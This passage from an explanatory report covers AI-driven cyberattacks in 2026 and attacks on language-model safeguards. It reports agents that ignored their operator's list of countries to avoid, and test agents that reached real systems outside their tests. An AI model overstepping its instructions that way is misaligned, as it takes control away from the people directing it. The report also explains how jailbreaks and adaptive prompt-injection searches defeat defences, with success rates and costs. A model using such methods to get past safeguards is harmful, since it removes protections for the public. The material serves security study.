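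| Speed-up for both | Flaws the attacker finds in a year | Share the defender finds | Attacker's flaws the defender has missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1% | 1 |
| 10 times | 10 | 10% | 9 |
| 100 times | 100 | 63% | 37 |
| 1,000 times | 1,000 | almost 100% | almost none |

At first the attacker gains, because the defender still misses most flaws. The attacker's advantage peaks at a speed-up of about 100, then collapses as the defender finds nearly all the flaws. Real flaws aren't all equally rare, so the advantage wouldn't fall as far, and the hardest flaws to find would last longest.

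The assumption about fixing is more doubtful. If both sides search 100 times faster but the defender can fix only a tenth of the flaws it would need to, the attacker ends the year with about 94 usable flaws instead of 37. Anderson anticipated a version of this problem when he joked that if a defender reported tens of thousands of flaws, Microsoft would automatically discard the reports.

The table also assumes that the two sides search independently, which may make the defender's position look worse than it is. If attackers and defenders use similar models, they may find the same flaws. A TechRadar article describes one possible instance, in which an automated search by the writer's company found a flaw in WordPress software that another researcher had found independently. One match is little evidence of how often this happens. If it is common, each fix would take more away from attackers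 than it does in Anderson's example, as long as users install it in time.

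## How fast attackers work, and what AI has changed

A patch protects a system only if someone installs it before attackers exploit the flaw. Security companies publish several figures on how much time defenders have, and these are easy to misread because each measures a different part of an attack. Many come from Mandiant, the part of Google that investigates break-ins for the affected organisations. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of these investigations in 2025.

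### How attackers get in

Mandiant could tell how the attacker got in for only some of its investigations. Exploits accounted for 32% of those and were the most common way in for the sixth year running. Voice phishing, in which the attacker talks someone into giving them access, came next at 11%. In another 10%, the attacker used a foothold that another group had already gained, and in 9% they logged in with stolen credentials.

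The 32% figure is too low in one respect, because Mandiant counts a way in as an exploit only if the flaw has a CVE record. It lists SQL injection separately, for example, although an attacker who types database commands into a web form is also exploiting a flaw. The online shop that never checks whose order it is showing would also fall outside the 32%, because nobody catalogues the flaws in one company's own website. The figure may be too high or too low in other respects, since organisations that call in Mandiant may not resemble those that don't. IBM, using different data and methods, put exploits at 40% of the incidents it saw, according to ComplexDiscovery.

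The figure also covers only the first round of the find-and-exploit cycle. If an attacker took the four-step route through the small company's web server, Mandiant would record how they reached the server but not the reused password or the backup script.

### How an average time-to-exploit can be negative

Time-to-exploit is the number of days between a patch's release and the first known exploitation of the flaw. Mandiant reports that the mean fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025.

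A flaw that attackers exploited before the patch has a negative value, and one large negative value can outweigh several positive ones. Suppose attackers first exploited four flaws 3, 5, 10 and 12 days after their patches, and a fifth 65 days before its patch. The mean is

(3 + 5 + 10 + 12 − 65) ÷ 5 = −7 days

although exploitation followed the patch in four cases out of five, and the median is 5 days. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, a summary on Google's website, takes the −7 to mean that attackers routinely exploit flaws before a patch exists. That may well be true, since the three flaws that Mandiant's investigators met most often in 2025 were all zero-days, but the mean doesn't establish it.

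A falling mean doesn't show that attackers have become quicker at turning patches into exploits, either. Suppose attackers exploit half of a set of flaws 30 days before the patch and the other half 30 days after it, for a mean of zero. If the share of zero-days rises to 60%, the mean drops to −6 days without anyone working faster. Similarly, a single flaw that somebody had secretly exploited for two years before its patch would lower the mean of a set of 100 flaws by about 7 days.

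Patches can still matter when time-to-exploit is negative, because the measure records only the first known attack and most victims may come later. The WinRAR flaw had a time-to-exploit of −12 days, counted from ESET's discovery of the archive to the full release of the patch, yet most of its known attackers used it as an n-day. Mandiant's cases show the same pattern. At least four groups probably exploited a flaw in SAP NetWeaver, a platform for business software, before the patch of April 2025, and six more exploited it afterwards. For the SharePoint flaw in the ToolShell case, the figures were at least two groups before the July patches and three after.

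### The 22-second hand-off

Criminal groups often divide the work. One group breaks into many organisations, and another uses that access for something more damaging, such as ransomware, which encrypts the victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. The median time between the first group breaking in and the second group gaining access fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

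The 22-second figure mainly reflects a change in how attacker groups do business with each other. It doesn't measure how long it takes to break through a network. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) explains that the groups used to trade access on underground markets, and now increasingly work together directly. The first group installs the second group's preferred malware during the initial infection, so the second group has access almost at once, even if it doesn't use that access until later.

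It still matters to defenders because an alert about a minor infection used to give them some hours before a more dangerous group took over, and many security teams still give such alerts low priority. In 30% of the ransomware cases where Mandiant knew how the attackers got in, they had used access that another group had already gained, double the previous year's share.

Other attackers work slowly. Dwell time is the number of days an attacker spends inside a system before anyone detects them, and its median rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025. For espionage cases it was 122 days. Spies want to keep their access, so they use the system's own tools, delete traces and avoid unusual software. Mandiant attributes much of the increase to espionage cases and to North Korean IT workers who were hired under false identities.

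### Counting exploited flaws

Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) counts a flaw as a zero-day if attackers exploited it before a patch was public. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), it counted 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, so the yearly total has not risen steadily. The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026) reports that GTIG could attribute 42 of the 90 and linked 18 of those to companies that sell surveillance tools.

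These counts include only discovered zero-days. Every flaw in the 2025 total had a patch by the time Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) published, so the total excludes any zero-day that attackers were still using in secret. GTIG also warns that it relies partly on other people's reports, which it can't always confirm, and that the totals may change as past attacks come to light.

For 2026, GTIG has published counts up to August. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) and Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) give these figures:

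| GTIG's counts | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited flaws | 127 | 141 |
| Exploited flaws per month | 10.5 | 18 |
| Zero-days per month | 8 | 11 |
| Exploited flaws that GTIG rates high-risk | 28 | 75 |

The high-risk flaws account for the whole increase. Without them, the rate was 8.25 exploited flaws a month in both periods (99 in 2025 and 66 in the first eight months of 2026). GTIG assigns these risk ratings itself, and they differ from the severity scores in CVE records.

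GTIG thinks most of the growth came from n-days, possibly because attackers are using AI to analyse patches and published exploits. Its counts support this only weakly. If the total includes every zero-day, the monthly averages imply that n-days rose from 2.5 a month in 2025 to 7 in 2026, an increase of 4.5, while zero-days rose by 3. But these averages are rounded, and the two increases are about equal when calculated using the 2025 totals of 127 exploited flaws and 90 zero-days.

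August also distorts the zero-day figure. GTIG counted 22 that month, and without them the 2026 average would be between nine and ten a month, not far above the 2025 level. With numbers this small, one vendor's batch of disclosures or one busy group of attackers can change a month's total, as GTIG cautions in ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026).

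Attackers still exploit few of the vulnerabilities that are disclosed. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, but GTIG saw attackers exploit only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed during the year. This share will probably rise, since attackers had only days or weeks to use the flaws disclosed in August. Some attacks also go unnoticed, so the true share may already be higher.

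Companies' counts of exploited flaws differ. Rapid7 (2026), a security company, counted 146 newly disclosed flaws with a severity score of 7 or more that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 71 the year before. That is more than GTIG's total for flaws of every severity. Trends within one company's figures are therefore more informative than comparisons between companies.

### Criminals with an AI-built zero-day

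We can't tell from these counts whether an attacker used AI, but four cases from 2026 show which parts of the cycle attackers have handed over to it.

*GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published on 11 May 2026, is one of Google Threat Intelligence Group's (GTIG) quarterly reviews of how attackers use AI. GTIG believed that a criminal group had used an AI model, probably not Google's Gemini, to find a zero-day and develop an exploit for it. The flaw was a logic error, and according to The Next Web, the code looked correct to traditional scanners. This fits the earlier observation that language models can notice when working code does the wrong thing.

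The group planned to use the exploit on a large number of targets, but GTIG found the flaw first and reported it to the vendor. The Next Web writes that this prevented the attack. Google claims only that it "may have prevented" the attack, according to the Fortune report that beSpacific's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reproduces. AI helped with the search and the exploit, but there is no sign that it was going to run the attack.

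### A credential-theft campaign in under six hours

The next case, from the second quarter of 2026, involved less discovery and more automation. An attacker, apparently after money, broke into an organisation's cloud infrastructure and used it to attack others. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the attacker planned, built and ran the campaign in less than six hours, using an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions for agents. The campaign collected thousands of credentials belonging to third parties.

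The agents managed scans for vulnerable systems, fixed errors as they arose, and changed the network addresses the attack came from. The traffic came from the first victim's legitimate addresses, which presumably made it less suspicious.

GTIG considered the campaign important for its speed and independence rather than its technique, which CyberInsider says was not new. When GTIG described the case in September, it added that it had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets.

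### PaperCut, August 2026

PaperCut makes software that organisations use to manage printers. In late August 2026, attackers exploited two zero-day flaws in it. By chaining them, an outsider could run commands on a PaperCut server without logging in. PaperCut confirmed the attacks and released emergency patches.

Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, reports that security researchers used language models to turn those patches into working exploits within a day of disclosure. Four days after disclosure, a much larger campaign began. GreyNoise, a company that monitors attack traffic, traced the campaign to an attacker it believes speaks Russian.

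Help Net Security's *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* (2026) reports that the attacker set up a private copy of the vulnerable software, along with the kind of server that manages accounts on a Windows network, and rehearsed on it while compiling lists of targets. Rehearsing makes sense because each retry against a real victim risks detection. The attacker went from an empty workspace to running commands on a real victim's server in under four hours. Two hours later, they had a domain administrator account, which controls the computers and accounts across a Windows network.

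AI agents then did most of the work. They ran on OpenAI's Codex software with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and used publicly available hacking tools. GreyNoise identified 395 victims in 48 countries. At one point the agents compromised 11 organisations in 26 seconds. At an American high school, they gained domain administrator access seven minutes after getting in.

It is less certain how much of the exploit AI built. Help Net Security reports that the attacker built it before handing over to the agents. Riley says the campaign is believed to have used language models to build its exploits, and TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* says this is likely. These accounts are compatible if the attacker directed a model while building the exploit.

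An ordinary script can also run one exploit against hundreds of servers in seconds, so the 26 seconds alone are weak evidence that AI made a difference. The agents' work after entry is better evidence, because networks differ and the agents had to decide what to try next in each one. Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* quotes GTIG's Kelli Vanderlee as saying that agents now explore several attack paths and correct their own errors.

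The agents went much less far with most victims than with the high school:

| What the attacker obtained | Victims |
|---|---|
| Access to the PaperCut server | 395 |
| Credentials | 280 |
| Operating-system or domain secrets | 147 |
| Domain administrator | 12 |

Only about 3% of the organisations lost control of their whole domain. Those takeovers took between 5 and 144 minutes. The other networks may have stopped the agents, the agents may have had nothing more to gain there, or the attacker may have intended to return. GreyNoise couldn't tell whether the attacker planned to use the access for theft or ransomware, or to pass it on.

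The agents also did not follow all of their instructions, so the attacker lost some control by handing the work to them. The attacker had listed 28 countries to avoid, most of them in the former Soviet region, but GreyNoise found victims in Russia, Kazakhstan and other countries on the list.

### Exploit_agent, November 2026

The PaperCut attacker prepared an exploit for two particular flaws, while the operator of exploit_agent had also automated the choice of flaw. GTIG found exploit_agent on a server that its owner had left exposed to the internet, and described it on 16 November 2026.

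Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes a system that compared the code of popular web applications before and after each patch, looked for the flaw the patch had fixed, drafted an exploit and ran it. The system used several language models, some on the operator's own machines and others through outside services. It combined the patch comparison that human attackers already do with the later steps.

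According to Vanderlee, it was the first case GTIG had identified in which an attacker used language models to automate everything from finding the vulnerability to breaking in. Two months earlier, GTIG had said it had seen no such system in use. A person still had to set up the system and supply the access keys for the models. Russian-language comments in the configuration file called the system a "pilot".

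The same server held data stolen from victims, and the operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. The server also held scripts for guessing passwords, planting webshells (small programs that let an attacker send commands through a website) and removing rival attackers' webshells. Some of the stolen data may therefore have come from attacks that didn't use exploit_agent's exploits. We know that someone ran the whole sequence against real targets, but not how often it worked.

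GTIG suggests that attackers may find it more efficient to use language models on n-days than on zero-days, because a patch limits how much the model has to examine.

Other attackers build their tools from free software. Several open-source frameworks use AI agents for penetration testing. GTIG saw an attacker use one of them, CAIRN, during an intrusion in the American aerospace sector. On 13 November, the FBI warned that attackers had been using another, ARTEX, since at least August against organisations in sectors including finance, government and healthcare.

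### Testing AI on a simulated network

Reports of real attacks include little information about failures, because victims and investigators mostly see the attempts that made some progress. In a controlled test, testers can count every attempt. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, has such a test, which simulates a 32-step attack on a network.

With so many steps, the result depends heavily on whether the model can retry and whether anyone is watching. Suppose each try at a step works 90% of the time, independently of the others:

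| Conditions | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| One try per step | 3% |
| Unlimited tries, no defenders | 100% |
| Unlimited tries, defenders notice 10% of failures | 70% |
| Unlimited tries, defenders notice 50% of failures | 18% |

These figures come from the earlier formula for retries and detection. A model that completes every run on an undefended network might therefore complete fewer than one in five on a closely monitored network. Completing a run without defenders is good evidence that a model can chain exploits, but it provides almost no evidence that the model can do so unnoticed.

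Even a test can have real victims. During 2026, AI agents that companies were testing also reached real computer systems outside the tests.

### How far the evidence conflicts

VulnCheck looked at 1,061 flaws that AI discovered and found that attackers had exploited 14 of them in the first half of 2026. That is 1.3%, about the same as the rate for all flaws in VulnCheck's data. With only 14 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.2%, so attackers may be somewhat more or less likely to exploit AI-discovered flaws than others.

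GTIG's findings suggest that AI-discovered flaws are more attractive to attackers. In its data, half of the flaws probably discovered by AI let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the others. GTIG also cites a flaw that an AI research agent found in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group exploited it within four days of disclosure, and five more did so within a week. But GTIG thinks the difference in severity largely reflects where researchers point their agents, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that GTIG considers the exploitation of AI-discovered flaws an early indicator, not an established trend. The two companies' findings are therefore compatible, though both are weakened by the lack of reliable public records of which flaws AI found.

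VulnCheck's 1.3% is much higher than GTIG's one in 431, or 0.23%. But VulnCheck's rate for all flaws is also about 1%, so most of the gap probably comes from how the two companies record exploitation, and the gap is not evidence about AI.

More importantly, VulnCheck's result is about who found a flaw, while the PaperCut and exploit_agent cases are about who exploited one. An agent can exploit a flaw that a person found, and vice versa, so even if attackers ran every attack with AI, AI-discovered flaws could still make up a small share of the flaws they used.

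Mandiant doesn't regard 2025 as a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI, and blames most successful intrusions on human and systemic failures. This is also consistent with the four cases, which all come from 2026. It is, however, evidence against explaining the earlier figures by AI. Mean time-to-exploit had fallen from 63 days to −1 by 2024, and the number of exploited flaws in Rapid7's count doubled in 2025. Whatever caused those changes may still be having an effect, so the increase in 2026 need not be mainly due to AI.

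GTIG's monthly average for zero-days rose only from eight to 11, though attackers might be expected to use many more if AI makes new flaws so much easier to find. In ITPro, Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam suggests that AI may not yet be good enough to find important zero-days, or that attackers may be finding many without anyone noticing. He thinks the second explanation is less likely. The first fits poorly with Mythos Preview's results for defenders, although attackers may not have access to an equally capable model. GTIG's view that n-days are more efficient would explain the figures without either assumption.

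The agents' lack of stealth limits what they can do. GTIG says that the open-source frameworks currently "trade stealth for velocity", leaving traces in network traffic and code that make them easier to catch. Being noticed more often sharply lowers an attacker's chance of completing a long chain, but that calculation assumes defenders respond at once. An agent that needs seven minutes to take over a school's network can still succeed if it sets off an alert that nobody reads for an hour. GTIG also expects the agents to become stealthier.

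Exploits that don't work also cause problems for defenders. After the programming language PHP received patches for two flaws on 21 October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared online, many apparently written by language models. None worked. Attackers lose little by trying a false exploit, but defenders had to check each one because a working exploit would have been an emergency.

John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, says in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that attackers are mostly using existing methods, going after known but unfixed flaws faster and on a larger scale. Of the four cases, only the one from May began with a flaw that AI had apparently discovered from scratch. If attackers keep relying mostly on known flaws, prompt patching will still stop many AI-run attacks. But an organisation that takes a week to install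 a patch would have been too late for the PaperCut campaign, which began on the fourth day.

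## Repeated attacks on a language model's safeguards

Quick patching protects ordinary software because each patch removes a particular flaw, but a language model's safeguards may have no particular flaw to remove. A model can refuse a forbidden request in one wording and answer it in another, even though no line of code was written to cause the difference. An attacker can still run the find-and-exploit cycle by trying inputs and learning from the model's answers.

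### A region of inputs

The vulnerability here is a region of inputs on which the safeguards fail. A jailbreak is one input from that region, and rewordings of it often work too.

To define this more exactly, let B be all the inputs an attacker can make within a stated budget, such as every text of up to 1,000 words. For each input x, let p(x) be the probability that the model responds with the forbidden behaviour. The model's vulnerability under that budget is the probability for the worst input:

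V(B) = the largest p(x) for any x in B

Suppose a plain request gets a forbidden answer 0.1% of the time, and the best known rewording gets one 30% of the time. V is then at least 0.3. It could be much higher, because nobody can try every text of 1,000 words.

Researchers therefore usually measure vulnerability to particular attacks. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) defines vulnerability relative to a fixed family of attacks, so the attack success rate is a fair estimate of it. Maloyan proves an upper limit on vulnerability for attacks that change the input only slightly, provided the model always makes the same decision on the same input. The limit is based on how often small changes alter that decision. Many jailbreaks rewrite the whole request, and for changes that large the thesis provides only a model fitted to data.

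### How a jailbreak differs from a software exploit

An ordinary program in the same state gives the same result for the same input. Some exploits do fail at random, usually because of something like an unpredictable memory address. Most language models use randomness to produce answers, so a jailbreak may work on one try and fail on the next. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) give the example of a prompt that worked in five of ten attempts. They also found that attack success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points when an attack had to pass ten judgements in a row instead of one. That drop disappeared when they removed the randomness from the program judging the answers, so it came more from the judge than from the models.

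A software flaw also has an identifiable cause, such as a missing length check. A model's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers, and even full access to them may not reveal why an input works. For example, Maloyan worked on the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, whose organisers had trained a small model to produce certain outputs when it received secret trigger phrases. Maloyan could find substitute phrases that set off these outputs about 99% of the time, but recovered only about 17% of the real triggers, against a baseline of 14%. The result shows that finding an input that works can be much easier than finding out why it works, although planted behaviour is not the same as a failed safeguard.

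This makes it hard to fix one failure alone. A developer can train the model to refuse a particular jailbreak or add a filter that catches it, but other inputs in the same region may still work. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) adapted published jailbreaks for *AI Security Leaderboard*, a series of tests by the research organisation FAR.AI, because they expected companies to have blocked the exact wording. The underlying methods often still worked. If a developer has released the model's weights (its learned numbers) for anyone to download, it can't withdraw the copies people already have.

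A software exploit normally works against every machine running the same vulnerable version. A jailbreak likewise works for anyone using the same model and safeguards. It sometimes works on other models too, but much less predictably. Maloyan reports a transfer rate of 62.6% between open models for attacks on models that grade other models' answers. *PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) tested 198 attacks from online communities on nine commercial models and found only limited transfer. Different companies' models can share a weakness because they learn from similar text, but their safeguards may differ greatly.

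### The adaptive attack cycle

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, describe most adaptive attacks on language models as a cycle of four steps. The attacker proposes inputs, scores them by how the system responds, selects the most promising, and updates the inputs or the method of producing them. Four kinds of attacker carry out these steps in different ways:

| Attacker | Propose | Score | Select | Update |
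|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Calculate which small changes should make the forbidden output more likely | Measure how likely that output has become | Keep the best changes | Put them into the input |
| Reinforcement learning | Have an attacking model write an input | Rate the target's response | Give most weight to high-scoring inputs | Train the attacking model to write more like them |
| Search | Have a model rewrite earlier inputs | Have another model rate the results | Keep a varied pool of strong inputs | Draw on the pool for the next rewrites |
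| Human | Write or edit an input | Watch what the system does | Pick the most promising attempts | Revise them or change strategy |

A gradient measures how small changes to the input affect the output. Calculating it requires access to the model's internals. Gradients are also unreliable for text, because an attacker can't change a word by a small amount and has to replace it with another word, which may have a very different effect. Nasr and colleagues generally recommend the other three approaches, which can work using only the system's responses.

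The quality of the feedback largely determines how quickly the attacker improves. An attacker who learns only whether an attempt succeeded can't tell a near miss from a complete failure, so the search becomes random guessing. A fuzzer has the same problem with a program that checks four bytes at once. The search attacker avoided this problem by using a language model to read the target's responses and score each attempt from 1 to 10.

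Partial successes can speed up an attack considerably. The reinforcement-learning attacker at first got only low scores against a defence called Data Sentinel. Midway through training, it found a few inputs that got partly past the defence and quickly refined them into one that worked.

A score can also mislead the attacker. Against another defence, StruQ, the attacking model learned to raise its score by repeating the same text many times. This exploited a general tendency of language models and revealed little about the defence. Nasr and colleagues checked the attacks by hand to exclude such successes.

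### Twelve defences under attack

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences of four types: special instructions, training on known attacks, separate filters, and checks based on a secret. The original papers reported near-zero attack success rates for most of these defences, usually against a fixed set of attacks or a generic automated attack.

Eight of the defences faced the search attacker on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent does office tasks while untrusted text tries to redirect it. The attacker had up to 800 queries for each of 80 cases. The table compares its success rates with those of the benchmark's fixed attack for seven of these defences, on two models:

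| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
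| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence. A developer who tested any of these defences on that model with the fixed attack alone would have got a perfect score whether or not the defence worked.

The eighth defence, MetaSecAlign, is a model trained to resist such attacks. The search attacker succeeded against it 96% of the time, compared with a reported 2% for fixed attacks.

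Nasr and colleagues ran the reinforcement-learning attacker against the other four defences, with 32 sessions of five attempts for each case. The attacker succeeded in 98% of cases against RPO, a set of protective instructions, and in every case tested against both StruQ and the training method Circuit Breakers. Against Data Sentinel, it made the model do a different task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as without the defence. They used the gradient attacker only against RPO, where it succeeded in 96% of cases.

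Nasr and colleagues conclude that none of the 12 defences is robust. Their results support this, but don't show that every defence is useless. They say that defences based on instructions offered no improvement over an undefended model, but Spotlighting, which marks out trusted text, reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. Some of that difference may be due to chance, since results varied a lot between runs of the search. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would also break GPT-5 Mini in most cases, but they didn't test this.

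They also left out defences in which the agent plans its actions before reading any untrusted text. These defences suit only some tasks, but the attack would have been bound to fail against them in most of the chosen cases.

### What human attackers added

More than 500 people took part in a competition with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. They wrote untrusted text for AgentDojo tasks and watched the agent's reasoning and actions as it responded. They beat every challenge without being told which defences were in use.

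In the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attacker tried, at least one person succeeded in each, while the search attacker succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours people, because hundreds of them might attempt a scenario that the search attacker tried only once. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search attacker, and the other two did worse than it.

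Most submissions failed. Against MELON, which checks whether the agent takes the same actions when its original task is hidden, between 0% and 2.4% of submissions succeeded, depending on the model. These low rates are compatible with the humans' perfect record. If 1% of independent submissions work, 300 submissions have a 95% chance of including at least one success. A defence can therefore stop nearly every attempt and still fail when many people attack the same target.

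### Why asking again works

An attacker may succeed by sending the same input repeatedly. A language model builds its answer from tokens (words or pieces of words), usually choosing each one at random from a weighted list. Safety training makes a refusal much more likely but may leave a small probability of a forbidden answer, so each repetition gives the attacker another chance to get one. A setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary.

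The formula for repeated tries applies to independent tries at one request, but a model resists some requests much more strongly than others. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore treats each request's chance of success on a single try as an unknown drawn from a beta distribution, a common choice for modeling probabilities.

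For one simple distribution of this type with an average chance of 1%, the share of requests still unanswered after N tries is 99/(99 + N). The gap between this and a uniform 1% chance grows quickly:

| Tries per request | Requests answered if every chance is 1% | Requests answered if chances vary around 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 50% |
| 300 | 95% | 75% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 91% |

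Easy requests succeed early, so later tries mostly go to difficult ones. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) also found diminishing returns, with much of the increase coming between small and moderate numbers of tries.

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 2, a small open model from 2023, each of 50 harmful questions 100 times without a jailbreak. A simple test that looked only for refusal phrases counted at least one success for every question. A language model that judged whether the answers were specific and convincing counted successes for only half of the questions. Some of the supposed successes were incoherent or unrelated to the question.

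Repeated attempts also make it more likely that a judge will wrongly count at least one harmless answer as harmful. If the judge does this for 1% of harmless answers, the chance of at least one such mistake in 100 independent harmless answers is about 63%. Attackers can also misjudge answers. They can stop at the first good answer only if they can recognise it, and someone asking for technical help they don't understand may not know whether the answer is right.

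Judges can also make an entire type of attack look far more effective than it is. In the same study, translating requests into less common languages succeeded in 96% of cases by the refusal-phrase test but only 2.7% by the stricter one. For one of the models, 31 of the 50 selected answers had merely translated the request back into English. *SoK*, a review of 272 studies by Hong, Wu and colleagues, last updated in May 2026, concludes that an attack success rate depends on the model, attack, defence, sample of requests and judge together. Comparing rates from different papers can therefore be misleading.

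Repeating a request does little if the model always gives the same answer, or if a separate filter blocks every harmful answer the same way, so the attacker has to vary the input. Best-of-N, an attack that Monteuuis and colleagues describe, tries many altered versions of a request and succeeds if any one of them works.

### What it costs to jailbreak current models

Results from Llama 2 are weak evidence about current models, which developers usually protect with filters and monitoring as well as training. FAR.AI's tests from July 2026 provide more recent evidence, but they used many different jailbreaks instead of repeating one request.

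The tests were for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that work across many requests. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Timm and colleagues combined known techniques into 1,000 random jailbreaks, and an experienced tester put together another 500.

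| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random | Universal, of 500 expert-made | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

The $14,000 figure from *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) is a statistical lower limit, and the true cost could be far higher. After 1,000 failures, the chance that a random combination is universal is probably below 0.3%.

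An attacker who chooses techniques from experience does much better than one who combines them at random. The expert's jailbreaks mostly exploited weak areas that the random ones had found, but more reliably.

The zeros may be undercounts, because the automatic judges missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks in a sample that people checked. If those misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would appear to work on about 69% and wouldn't count as universal. The tests also excluded adaptive attacks, which Timm and colleagues expect to work best against the models that resist fixed attacks.

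Fixing a model's safeguards in one area doesn't necessarily help in others. The expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biological requests on Grok 4.3 and none on its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, the expert found about as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3, or more.

### Hours of expert work

AISI, the UK body behind the 32-step network test, also measures how long its experts need to develop a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025. For requests about biological misuse, the experts needed ten minutes to jailbreak the first system, because a publicly known jailbreak still worked. The second system took them more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. By the time of the report, AISI had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested.

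This is about a 40-fold increase in effort, but it compares only two systems in biology, one of the most heavily defended areas. AISI found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some other recent systems, and that safeguards outside biology were often much easier to get past. More capable models weren't noticeably harder to attack. The strength of the safeguards depended mainly on how much work the company had put into them.

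Two reports from 2026 concern cyber requests. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. *GPT-5.6*, OpenAI's safety report on that model, says the company spent over 700,000 hours of processor time searching automatically for universal jailbreaks. That is about 80 years on one processor of the type OpenAI uses as its unit. According to the security company Penligent, the same report describes AISI finding universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI blocked the ones it received, but AISI expected further testing to find similar methods.

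The six-hour figure suggests that a few hours of expert work could still be enough to get past safeguards in 2026, at least for cyber requests. The drop from seven hours doesn't mean that safeguards have weakened, because the two figures come from different subject areas and different systems.

FAR.AI, by contrast, found no universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in any area, including cyber. The results may differ because FAR.AI used fixed combinations of known techniques, whereas AISI's experts could revise their attacks after seeing how a model responded. OpenAI may also have strengthened the safeguards between the tests. Even if a model resists 1,500 fixed jailbreaks, a developer can't infer from that how long it will resist an expert who can adapt.

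### Do laboratory attackers have it too easy?

One objection to these results is that laboratory attackers get more queries and better feedback than real ones. Nasr and colleagues gave their search attacker the filters' confidence scores, which a company would normally keep private, and gave their reinforcement-learning attacker the description of each defence from the paper that proposed it. The people in the competition could see the agent's reasoning, while someone who plants instructions on a web page may never learn what the victim's agent did with them. A company can also close the account of a customer who sends hundreds of suspicious requests.

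Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to know whether the defences work, not how hard they are to break. Security researchers traditionally assume that the attacker knows the design and has plenty of computing power, because a defence shouldn't depend on the attacker lacking either. Nasr and colleagues accept that some defences are secure because breaking them takes an impossible amount of computation, but a day's work on a cluster of ordinary processors is far less than that.

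Their results also show that some of the extra help wasn't necessary. Counting only successful searches, the median on AgentDojo was between 13 and 110 queries, depending on the model and defence. Against MELON on one open model, the search attacker succeeded in 76% of cases without being told about the defence, and in 95% with full knowledge of it.

This reply is convincing against the claim that a defence makes a model secure. It is less useful to a company that wants to know how many real attacks will succeed, because that depends heavily on the attacker's costs and chances of getting caught, which Nasr and colleagues didn't measure. Their success rates are better evidence of what a determined attacker can achieve than of what a typical attacker will achieve.

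Limits on each account also restrain attackers less if they share their results. Gasmi and colleagues describe users on Reddit, Discord and other sites who test jailbreaks, share them and improve one another's versions, with new variants often appearing within days of a fix. Someone who starts from the group's best attempt benefits from hundreds of queries that other people made.

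## From a manipulated model to data and tools

Jailbreaking a chatbot that has no tools gives the attacker only text. If the model can also open files and send messages, an attacker who controls its actions has a foothold in someone else's system.

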